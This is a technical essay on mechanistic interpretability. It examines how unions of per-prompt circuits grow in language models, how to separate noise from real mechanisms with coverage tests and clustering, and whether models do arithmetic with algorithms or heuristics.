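Learned features can also inflate the union, because a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. Where one autoencoder has a single feature for Texas, a larger one may have separate features for Texas in addresses, sports reports and history. A dataset with all three kinds of text would then add three features to the union for what may be a single step in the computation. To check for this, a researcher can trace the same prompts with autoencoders of different sizes. If the union grows with the number of available features but the circuits work no better, splitting is a likely cause.

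Counting a component once per token position has a similar effect and is the easiest to detect. The union jumps whenever a prompt of a new length is added, and most of the growth disappears when we recount without positions. However, a head that does two different jobs at two positions in the sentence then counts as one component.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is the most thorough test so far of whether circuits that look different also work differently. In it, Makou, Niu and colleagues gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The rule is the same whichever words appear, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training data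 without changing the task.

They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a fifth condition that mixed all four. For each condition they drew three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. This gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit edges found in all five conditions |
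|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 73.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 50.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 36.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 38.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 27.2% |

(The 1B model keeps a larger share than the 410M model because it has fewer layers and heads, and so only about an eighth as many edges.)

Two circuits from the same band differ almost as much as two from different bands, so the last column alone doesn't show that larger models have largely separate circuits for common and rare words. The gap between bands is statistically reliable in every model but never exceeds 0.032.

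Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered by running each circuit on the other conditions' prompts. Accuracy was on average only 2 to 3 percentage points lower than on the circuit's own prompts. They also checked which edges the circuits needed. The edges found in all five conditions were not enough, and in the 1.4B model they recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. Edges found in just one condition contributed almost nothing, and about nine in ten of them appeared in only one of the three draws.

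They also report that adding "band-specific" edges to the shared core helps the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band the edges came from. In the 1.4B model, the gain on the edges' own band is 76 points, the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. If edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing, they can't account for that gain. The test probably added every edge outside the core, in which case it mainly confirms that whole circuits transfer.

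Makou and colleagues also ran an experiment that didn't rely on the circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the last word with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, practically as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. A smaller repeat of the main study on subject-verb agreement again found circuits that differed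 in structure but worked on each other's prompts.

This is good evidence that most of the extra edges are not separate mechanisms for rare or common words. A union of the 15 circuits for one model would contain many edges that the task doesn't need.

One result from the 1.4B model fits less well. Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. The averages partly hide this gap because high accuracy on transfers to easier prompts offsets low accuracy on transfers to harder ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words keep more edges. That seems plausible, especially as the pattern mostly reversed on subject-verb agreement, where those circuits were not consistently larger. Even so, a union of circuits built from common words alone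 might miss edges that rare words need.

The study also doesn't show what happens at the level where unions grow fastest. Its components are edges between heads and MLP blocks, so two bands could share an edge into an MLP block but use different neurons inside it. It ignores token positions, which could make circuits seem to transfer better than they do. Each circuit comes from 1,050 prompts, so an edge that only a handful of them need may be missing from every circuit. The copying task has a single rule by design. On a task that a model solves in several ways, the same kind of structural difference might reflect different mechanisms, and Makou and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

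### Controls, from cheapest to most demanding

The first control is to trace each prompt several times, say three, and keep only the neurons that appear in at least two of the three circuits. A neuron with a 0.1% chance of wrongly entering one circuit then has about a 3 in a million chance of wrongly being kept. In the example with 350,208 neurons, that leaves about one wrong neuron per prompt and about 1,050 after 1,000 prompts, instead of 221,000.

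The vote can't remove a mistake that the method makes every time, so the repeats should differ in ways that ought not to affect the result. A researcher can change the name in the corrupted sentence, use an average as the baseline instead of a corrupted prompt, or add a second scoring method, since EAP-IG and RelP often disagree. Paraphrases also help, but they are harder to interpret because new wording may change the circuit itself. It also helps to record the union of all the repeats for one prompt. If ten traces of one sentence give a union three times as large as a single trace, a similar increase over ten different sentences is weak evidence of new mechanisms.

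Makou and colleagues found that keeping only the edges chosen in most of the draws raised accuracy by about 5 points. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extends this idea to image classifiers, keeping a component only if its probability of inclusion over many randomised runs passes a threshold. The resulting circuits were highly stable across 40 repetitions, though a stable circuit can still be wrong. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a task circuit stable only if the average overlap across 100 resampled datasets is at least 0.8.

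Each random circuit in the baseline should have the same number of components in each layer as the corresponding real circuit. Otherwise the real curve may fall below the baseline just because the tracing method favours late layers, which leaves fewer components to find.

The third control is to require a minimum causal effect. An attribution score only estimates this effect, so before adding a new component to the union, we can ablate it on the prompt where it first appeared and check whether the answer changes by at least, say, 0.5%. Testing only the new components limits the number of ablations.

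The effect of replacing an activation depends on the value used. In another experiment, Yavuz picked 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capitals. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same on every question. A researcher who tested only with zeros would have counted these neurons as part of the circuit, even though they don't indicate which capital is right. Using values from another prompt of the same task avoids this mistake.

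Requiring a minimum effect can also be too strict. If two neurons can replace each other, ablating either one alone may have no effect, and both would fall below the minimum. It is therefore safer to also ablate the new neurons together.

The last control prunes the union itself. It removes one component at a time, runs the remaining components on every traced prompt, and restores the removed component if faithfulness on any prompt falls below the target. Checking only the average would bring back the problem of rare but decisive components. In the earlier example with five prompts, this procedure can remove B from the union of A, B, C and D if 70% faithfulness is enough. When components are interchangeable, it keeps only one of them. The order of removal determines which one stays, so the final list is not the only one that would work. For large unions, removing components in batches is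 more practical.

### The coverage test

Pruning shows which components the traced prompts need, but not whether the list works for other prompts. The coverage test does. Build the union $U_n$ from the first $n$ prompts and freeze it. Then take $m$ prompts that played no part in building it, ablate everything outside the union, and measure faithfulness on each one separately. Coverage is the share of these prompts on which the union does well enough:

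$$\text{coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{NDF}(U_n, x_j) \ge 0.8\big]$$

Repeating this for $n$ = 10, 100 and 1,000 with the same unseen prompts gives a second curve to plot beside the growth curve. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a frozen union, although Makou and colleagues' tests across frequency bands come close.

Two invented tasks show why the second curve is needed. In the "spare parts task", every prompt requires the same 50 steps. The model has 100 interchangeable components for each step, and the tracing method picks one at random. The other task is the version of the tail task with 1,000 equally common templates, each needing 20 shared components and 30 of its own. All 50 components contribute equally, so on a new template the shared ones provide only 40% of the answer.

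| Prompts traced | Spare parts: union | Spare parts: coverage | Templates: union | Templates: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 478 | 100% | 319 | 1% |
| 100 | 3,170 | 100% | 2,876 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 18,989 | 63% |

After 100 prompts the two unions are about the same size, so the growth curves alone may not distinguish the two kinds of task. In the spare parts task, the first circuit already works on every prompt, and the thousands of components added later were never needed. In the template task, coverage rises with the number of components because each new template requires new ones.

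If coverage levels off while the count keeps rising, the later components were not needed for the unseen prompts at the chosen level of faithfulness. They could still matter for the last 20% of the answer, or on prompts too rare to appear in the test set. Coverage that levels off at a low value suggests the tracing method keeps missing something.

The score needs care because the test scores one prompt at a time. For one agreement sentence, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by only 0.27, while larger circuits missed it by as much as 80. Such extreme values mostly come from prompts on which the model barely prefers the right answer. These prompts would count as failures even with NDF, so it is better to exclude them in advance and report how many there were.

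The test must also ablate the same kind of unit that makes up the union. If the union is a set of edges, only those edges should stay intact. Makou and colleagues compared this with the common, looser test, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. For the edges shared by all five conditions, accuracy was 22 points higher under the looser test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. A union could therefore easily pass a looser coverage test because of edges it doesn't contain.

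The main weakness of the coverage test is that a large enough union will pass simply because it contains most of the model. The false union of 221,000 neurons might well reproduce the answer on most new prompts. Every coverage figure therefore needs a comparison with random sets that match the union's number of components in each layer. If the union covers 95% of new prompts and random sets cover 90%, tracing has added very little to coverage.

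Even a clear advantage over random sets may come entirely from components found on the first few prompts. The later components can be tested by adding random components to the union from 100 prompts until it is as large as the union from 1,000, then comparing the coverage of the two. If coverage is equal, the components added by the last 900 prompts were no more useful than random ones.

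## Splitting a dataset into groups that share a mechanism

The union of circuits across prompts can be much larger than any single circuit even when the model has only a few circuits, each handling a whole group of prompts. Suppose a dataset has three equal-sized groups, and each prompt uses 20 components common to all three groups plus 30 specific to its own. If we trace one group after another, the growth curve rises in steps, from 50 components to 80 to 110, and stays flat in between.

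The steps disappear if we add the prompts in random order. The union then averages 50 components after one prompt, 70 after two, 98 after five and 108 after ten, a smooth curve with no sign of three groups. A researcher who doesn't already know the groups has to find them by comparing the circuits.

### How to group circuits

Take five invented circuits, each treated as a set of components:

| Prompt | Circuit |
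|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, D |
| 4 | A, E, F |
| 5 | A, E, F, G |

The Jaccard distance between two circuits is 1 minus their overlap:

$$d(C_i, C_j) = 1 - \frac{|C_i \cap C_j|}{|C_i \cup C_j|}$$

Circuits 1 and 2 share three of four components, so their distance is 0.25. Circuits 1 and 4 share one of five, so theirs is 0.8.

Average-linkage clustering starts with every prompt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average. Here it merges prompt 1 with prompt 2 and prompt 4 with prompt 5, both at a distance of 0.25, and then adds prompt 3 to the first pair at 0.375. The last merge would join the two remaining groups at 0.83, and this large jump suggests stopping at two groups.

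Each group's representative is the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others, which is circuit 2 in the first group. A representative is easier to study than an average because it comes from an actual prompt, but in larger groups it will usually lack components that other members use. We therefore still need a union and a growth curve for each group. If we add the five prompts in order, the union has 3, 4, 4, 6 and 7 components, jumping from 4 to 6 at prompt 4.

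Even if the curve inside every group flattens, a new prompt may still belong to no known group. The rule for components seen only once can estimate how often this will happen, with groups in place of components. If 1,000 prompts form 12 groups and four of those groups contain only one prompt each, the next prompt has roughly a 4 in 1,000 chance of starting a new group.

### More formats, the same 26 heads

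*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an early example of growth in steps. It compares the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small across three formats. The first is the ordinary sentence. The second adds "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink, so Mary's name occurs twice. The third also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so her name occurs three times.

The 26-head circuit from 2022 did better on the new formats than the whole model, which the paper attributes to the ablation. In that circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the duplicate token heads, so ablating everything else removes the competing signal that "Mary" has also occurred before. The intact model receives both signals, which lowers its confidence in the answer. A circuit's success on a new format is therefore not evidence that the model uses the same circuit there.

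The researchers then repeated the 2022 search on each new format and found the same 26 heads both times. The circuits had 110 edges for the ordinary sentence, 120 with two mentions of Mary and 130 with three, and each contained all the edges of the one before. Each new format therefore added edges to the union but no heads. But the two new circuits were only 77% and 78% faithful, so other heads may contribute to the rest.

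These circuits average over many prompts, which seemed to hide differences between the prompts. When a prompt mentioned Mary twice, the model's logit difference was about 2.8 if Mary came first in the sentence and 1.2 if John did. The paper links this gap to a head in layer 2 that mostly attends to whichever name came first.

### Tracing what makes a head attend

Franco and colleagues looked for such differences by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt and then clustering the circuits. Their method, ACC++, is designed to explain why each attention head attends where it does. It needs only one run of the model per prompt and no corrupted prompt.

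Before a head converts its attention scores into weights, the score for attending from token $d$ to token $s$ is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

$x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, and $\Omega$ is a matrix built from the head's weights. The right-hand side uses a standard decomposition of $\Omega$ into separate channels, 64 per head in GPT-2 Small. Each channel has a strength $\sigma_k$ and reads one direction, $u_k$, at the attending token and another, $v_k$, at the attended token.

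The residual stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote into it, so the score splits further into one contribution for each pair of a component and a channel. Franco and colleagues call what a component writes into a channel a signal. For a head that attends strongly to some token, ACC++ does the following:

1. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight. The weights over all tokens sum to 1, so a signal that raises every token's score equally gets no credit.
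2. It removes signals in order of this estimate and recomputes the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, or about 17% for 15 tokens.
3. It adds the removed signals to the circuit as edges and repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them.

The search starts from the components that directly affect the correct answer's logit and works backwards, tracing signals at both the attending and attended tokens.

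| Model | Nodes per IOI prompt | Edges per IOI prompt | Edges with the earlier version, ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 | 154 | 639 |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 354 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87 | 215 | 7,086 |

The earlier version also gave an average of 205 nodes in GPT-2 Small, which has only 156 heads and MLP blocks. The table must count the same component separately at different token positions, so 85 nodes doesn't mean that one sentence uses more than half of the model's heads and MLP blocks.

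The thirty-fold drop for Gemma again shows that circuit size depends on the method. ACC++ also stops once it has explained the attention, rather than once its circuit reproduces the answer, and it doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. The signals do matter for the answer, since ablating them changed the models' performance on IOI much more than ablating random signals did. But we can't tell from these numbers how many components a prompt needs for, say, 80% faithfulness.

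### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

For the clustering, Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. Recipient-first sentences name the recipient of the object before the giver ("Mary and John ... John gave"), and subject-first sentences name the giver first ("John and Mary ... John gave"). For each model, they kept the sentences it answered correctly and described each circuit by its pairs of edges and channels, ignoring token positions.

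In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into one cluster for each name order, with no clear division by wording within each cluster. In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma 2 2B, they tended somewhat to separate by name order, but several clusters mixed name orders and wordings. If the groups explain most of the variation, a growth curve ordered by cluster should have two steps in GPT-2 Small and many in Pythia. Gemma's circuits may depend on unlabelled details, or the differences between them may partly be noise.

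We can't check this against the size of the union, because Franco and colleagues don't report it. They say only that the circuits use a few of the 10,296 possible edges in GPT-2 Small. Their totals of 13,406 signals from 100 prompts in that model and 22,223 in Gemma seem to count a recurring signal every time it occurs, rather than once, as a union would. The totals average 134 and 222 signals per prompt, which is about the size of one circuit.

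Describing circuits by edges instead of nodes made the clusters clearer, and describing them by channels made the clusters clearer still. Head (9,9), a name mover head in layer 9, shows why. It appears in the representative circuits for both name orders, so it looks shared when circuits are described only by their heads. But the combined signals it receives at the last word point in partly opposite directions in the two circuits.

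Franco and colleagues interpreted each signal by collecting texts in which it was strong and having a language model describe what the texts had in common. In the subject-first example, "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes the matching signal at the last word, so head (9,9) attends to "Kelly". In the recipient-first example, the correct name is the first of the pair, and the head relies on vaguer signals about parallel or repeated structure.

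This account is plausible, but it is based on one representative sentence per name order and on descriptions written by a language model. In an automated test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that matched their own texts reliably better than random ones, compared with 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

Separate clusters can also have similar mechanisms. In Pythia, the circuits for "were working at the store" and "were commuting to the station" are highly similar. The main difference comes from the second sentence's extra "to", which the model has to distinguish from the "to" before the answer. In GPT-2 Small, a head in layer 3 receives nearly the same signals in subject-first sentences as a different head in layer 4 in recipient-first ones. The Jaccard distance counts these heads as two unrelated components even if they do the same job.

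### Four languages

Franco and colleagues repeated the analysis on 800 IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using the multilingual model mGPT. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks appeared in all four languages. When they clustered the circuits by signals, these separated first by name order and then, within each order, by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. Adding a new language would therefore barely raise a growth curve for heads, but it would probably raise one for signals.

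They also compared the average distance between two languages' circuits with measures of how closely the languages are related. The correlation was 0.83 for syntactic differences and 0.88 for family relationship. Gemma's correlations were similar (0.80 and 0.84), although its circuits clustered by language and not by name order. These correlations are weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them. In Gemma, four other measures of language distance, including sound systems and geography, showed no significant correlation.

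### One faithful circuit for two tasks

A researcher who traces only one circuit for a whole dataset may never notice any groups. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find one circuit for each task and one for an even mixture of both. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

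| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92% | −17% |
| Entity binding | 12% | 60% |
| Even mixture | 92% | 70% |

(A negative score means that the circuit did worse than the model with every edge ablated.)

The circuits for addition and entity binding are nearly useless on each other's prompts, yet the mixed circuit is at least as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit. The mixed circuit mostly combines the other two, with 28% of its edges in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. High average faithfulness therefore shows that a circuit contains enough parts to do the task, but not that the prompts share a mechanism.

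The mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges but loses no faithfulness on addition, so more than half of the addition circuit was probably unnecessary. That would explain how two mechanisms fit in a circuit the size of one. With a tighter size limit, faithfulness on one of the tasks might have dropped.

With EAP-IG, every evenly mixed circuit scored at least 46% on both of its tasks, across ten combinations of models and task pairs. In GPT-2 Small, IOI sentences needed to make up only 30% of a dataset shared with a task of continuing a repeated list of names for the mixed circuit to reach 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit. But mixing two tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that works for both. With plain EAP, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 71% on addition but only 8% on entity binding.

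### Do circuits work on other versions of the same task?

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of words. For example, they replaced the names in IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y", or asked about the eighth box in a list instead of the first. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on other versions that differed in only one respect, giving 136 pairs across three models. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the other version's own circuit by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

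| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

They regard the seven pairs in the last column as the strongest evidence that versions of one task can use different mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, it may contain the other mechanism, or the two may partly overlap. In GPT-2 Small, none of the seven IOI pairs transferred in both directions. One of these pairs compares the two name orders, and its result supports the split that Franco and colleagues found with a different tracing method.

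In 129 of the table's 136 pairs, at least one circuit transfers, so a single circuit covers both versions. This doesn't prove that the two versions share a mechanism, since the mixed circuits also covered two tasks. But it suggests that we may need far fewer circuits than there are versions to cover them all.

Some of the failures may be noise, because the expected variation covers only the choice of test prompts. The circuit search can also return a different circuit when a researcher resamples the data. Edge overlap was a poor guide to transfer. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.54 when both did. Clustering by overlap might therefore find the most extreme differences but miss pairs in which only one circuit transfers.

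### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose Data-driven Circuit Discovery, which groups the prompts first and then finds a circuit for each group with any existing method. For each prompt, they score every edge with EAP-IG and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. This gives each prompt a list of up to about a million ones and zeros, marking which edges were kept. They compress each list to 20 numbers and group the prompts with k-means, which places each prompt in the group with the nearest average.

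They tested this on three models, using one mixture of tasks per model, without telling the method which task each prompt came from. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, the method formed seven groups, four for IOI and three for repeated lists. Each group's circuit was faithful on its own task and close to useless on nearly all prompts from the other. Circuits from random groups of prompts worked about equally well on both tasks, so splitting the data isn't enough to produce this pattern.

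Within a single task, the method worked only for the largest differences. On the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, all of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts were in a group dominated by their own version. For four of the seven pairs, the groups' circuits also clearly covered different versions, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary for two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, the results were not consistently clearer than those from random groups.

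Sorting prompts correctly by version is easier than finding mechanisms, because different wording can change the attribution scores even when the model uses the same mechanism. Tests of the circuits are therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than the make-up of the groups, which Rai and colleagues treat as hypotheses.

### How many groups?

Both methods require the researcher to choose the number of groups, either by deciding at what distance average-linkage clustering stops merging or by setting the number in advance for k-means. For the mixed tasks, Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the prompts cluster with how tightly data without real groups would. Within a single task it produced too many groups, so they used the known number of versions instead. That is fine for testing a method, but it can't be done on a dataset whose groups are unknown.

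More groups always seem to fit better. If every prompt is its own group, each group's circuit suits its only member perfectly, and no growth curve inside a group can ever rise. But such a grouping explains nothing, and the union is exactly as large as before. The five invented circuits show the trade-off:

| Number of groups | Average components needed to explain one prompt | Components listed over all groups |
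|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 17 |

The middle column uses the union of the prompt's group. Going from one group to two removes three components from the explanation of each prompt and adds one to the total list. Going from two groups to five removes an average of 0.6 components from each explanation and adds nine to the list. Two groups are clearly the better choice here, though the choice will rarely be this clear with real data.

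A stricter test is to form the groups on half of the prompts, assign each new prompt from the other half to the nearest group, and measure how well that group's union works on it. A further split is worth keeping only if its unions are smaller and still cover the new prompts, and if random groups of the same sizes do worse. But we have to trace a new prompt before we can assign it this way. Rai and colleagues leave open how best to assign new prompts and what to do with groups that nobody can describe.

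It also helps to start with too many groups and merge any two whose circuits work on each other's prompts. This should undo splits caused by noise or by components that can replace each other. But it can also merge groups with distinct mechanisms if each circuit is large enough to contain both, so the circuits should be as small as the target faithfulness allows.

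## Judging whether growth means one algorithm or many heuristics

The growth of a task's union doesn't by itself establish whether a model uses one algorithm or many heuristics, even after a researcher has removed measurement error and sorted the prompts into groups. Continued growth suggests that the model has no general method, only a large collection of heuristics, each of which covers some inputs and raises the score of some answers. If the curve flattens early, that suggests a compact algorithm, a single procedure that handles every input and takes far less space to describe than a list of cases. Arithmetic is a good task for testing these inferences because people know algorithms for it and several teams have studied how language models do it.

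### Why an algorithm should saturate

A person who adds 347 and 231 column by column uses the same table of digit sums and the same carrying rule as for any other addition. If a model worked this way, a modest sample of problems would use every part of the procedure, and the circuits for the next thousand problems would contain nothing new. Heuristics apply to fewer problems, so a rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the answer is 900. A model that relies on such rules needs more of them as the numbers get larger, and the union of its circuits should grow whenever a researcher adds a new kind of problem.

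*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) argues that if a model learns a different algorithm for each input length, it must fail beyond some length, because it has a finite number of parts. If this is right, a growth curve could reveal a risk of failure on untested inputs, which an accuracy score can't do.

The inference depends on two assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that the sampled prompts are varied enough to trigger the heuristics that haven't appeared yet. The second is that an algorithm uses the same components every time it runs.

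### Heuristics that saturate, and an algorithm that keeps growing

When both numbers are between 0 and 99, a sum has only 199 possible values. A model could have one neuron for each value, active on exactly the problems with that answer. This would be a lookup table with no general procedure. By the growth formula, its union would contain about 74 neurons after 100 random problems and about 180 after 1,000. The curve would flatten because the union could never exceed 199 neurons.

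The table below gives the final size of the union for four invented ways of storing addition.

| What the model has a neuron for | Numbers up to 99 | Numbers up to 999 | Numbers up to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Each answer | 199 | 1,999 | 19,999 |
| Each last digit, and each block of ten answers | 30 | 210 | 2,010 |
| Each pair of digits in each column, ignoring carries | 200 | 300 | 400 |

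All four curves flatten once the researcher traces enough problems within one range of numbers. For numbers up to 99, the heuristics (third row) have a smaller union than column addition (fourth row). The difference becomes clear only with longer numbers. Going from three digits to four makes the heuristics' union nearly ten times larger, while column addition needs another 100 neurons.

A circuit for column addition grows because a model that writes its answer as one token has to compute every column at the same token position in a single run. Each neuron computes only one number there, so the neuron for 7 + 1 in the units column can't also handle 7 + 1 in the tens column. The model therefore needs a separate table of digit sums for each column, while a person can reuse one.

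The opposite mistake is to take one algorithm for a collection of heuristics. In the spare parts task from earlier, one procedure gave a long rise because the tracing method chose among interchangeable components. A long rise can also happen when no two components are interchangeable. For example, a model might have 1,000 neurons arranged around a dial and solve every problem by turning a pointer to the answer, which activates the 14 neurons nearest the pointer. The union would have about 131 neurons after 10 random problems and 756 after 100. If the pointer activated 144 neurons instead, the union would already have 789 after 10. The length of the rise therefore depends on how narrowly each neuron responds, even when the algorithm stays the same.

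### The case for heuristics in arithmetic

The claim that language models do arithmetic with heuristics comes mainly from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 - 68 =", covering the four basic operations, with division rounded down to a whole number. Numbers and answers had to be single tokens, which in Llama3-8B allows values up to 1,000, but most of the experiments used numbers up to 300. The study kept only problems that the model answered correctly. This filter matters most for the two older models, since Pythia-6.9B got 30% of the additions right and GPT-J 23%, compared with 97% for Llama3-8B.

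To find the circuit, they replaced the activation of one head or MLP block at a time with its activation on another, randomly chosen problem, then measured how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. In Llama3-8B, the circuit consists of all the MLP blocks plus six heads for addition, subtraction and division, or 20 for multiplication. Its average faithfulness is 96%. The heads mainly copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer.

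Next they ranked the neurons in 16 of these later layers by average effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer (about 1.5%), for a total of 3,200 neurons per operator, was enough for high faithfulness when the rest were set to their averages.

They then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem. Many of the plots had patterns that a person could recognise. One neuron is most active on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, and seem to supply information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of rule:

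- **Range:** a number or the answer lies within a given interval.
- **Remainder:** a number or the answer leaves a given remainder after division by a given divisor.
- **Digit pattern:** certain digits have given values, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Identical numbers:** the two numbers in the problem are equal.
- **Several answers:** the neuron promotes two to four unrelated answers, a type they used only for division.

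To test whether a neuron matched a rule that covers, for example, 1,000 problems, the researchers took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron activated most strongly and checked how many the rule also covered. For rules that promote answers directly, they ranked problems by the activation multiplied by the neuron's effect on the right answer's logit. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and a neuron could match several rules. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator were heuristics.

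A neuron's overlap with a rule is stronger evidence that the two are related when the rule covers fewer problems. Half of all problems have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by about 50%, not far below the 60% cut-off. For a rule that covers 5% of problems, an unrelated neuron would be very unlikely to reach 60%.

The knockout experiments are stronger evidence. In one, Nikankin and colleagues set all of a rule's neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covered and 100 that it didn't. On average, accuracy fell by 29 points on the covered problems, from about 95%, and by less on the others. They say the model still got most of the covered problems right because a neuron often misses some of the problems its rule should cover, and because several rules support each answer.

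The other experiment took a single problem, identified the rules that covered it, and compared ablating the neurons that best matched those rules with ablating the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when the ablated neurons matched the rules that applied. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training tested, so heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier mechanism.

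These experiments show that the rules predict which neurons a problem needs, but not that the model lacks an algorithm. The neurons on the invented dial would pass both tests, because ablating the ones near 95 would make the model fail on problems with that answer but not on most others.

Nikankin and colleagues also did not measure a growth curve. They chose the number of neurons, 3,200, in advance. They ranked neurons by average effect, so the list could easily omit some that matter for only a few sums.

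### Neurons shared between operators

Nikankin and colleagues say that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it. This figure seems to come from their measure of overlap, which averages 54%. The measure divides the number of neurons important to both of two operators by the number important to either. If two sets of 3,200 neurons overlap by 54%, they share about 2,244 neurons, or 70% of each set, so at most about 30% of an operator's neurons can be unique to it.

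By the same calculation, adding a second operator raises the union from 3,200 neurons to about 4,156. Four operators would need at most about 6,070 if every pair overlapped equally. That is less than half of what four separate sets would need, so even a heuristic account involves a good deal of neuron reuse across operators.

### Counting rules instead of neurons

About 2,900 of the 3,200 neurons for an operator match at least one rule, but there may be far fewer rules than neurons. Remainder rules use 11 possible divisors, which together allow 83 remainders. Each remainder can apply to the first number, the second number or the answer, so there are only 249 remainder rules, and many neurons may share the same one.

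An invented model shows how much this can matter. It has ten rules, one for each last digit of the answer, and 290 neurons for each rule. On any problem, five of the 290 neurons for the right digit produce that digit, and the five vary from problem to problem. The model exaggerates the finding that neurons often don't respond to some of the problems their rule covers.

| Problems traced | Neurons in the union | Rules in the union |
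|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 460 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2,384 | 10 |

After 1,000 problems, the next one would still add about one new neuron, but the last new rule probably turned up within the first 50. A researcher counting neurons would therefore conclude that the model has many heuristics, some still undiscovered, while one counting rules would conclude that ten rules cover everything.

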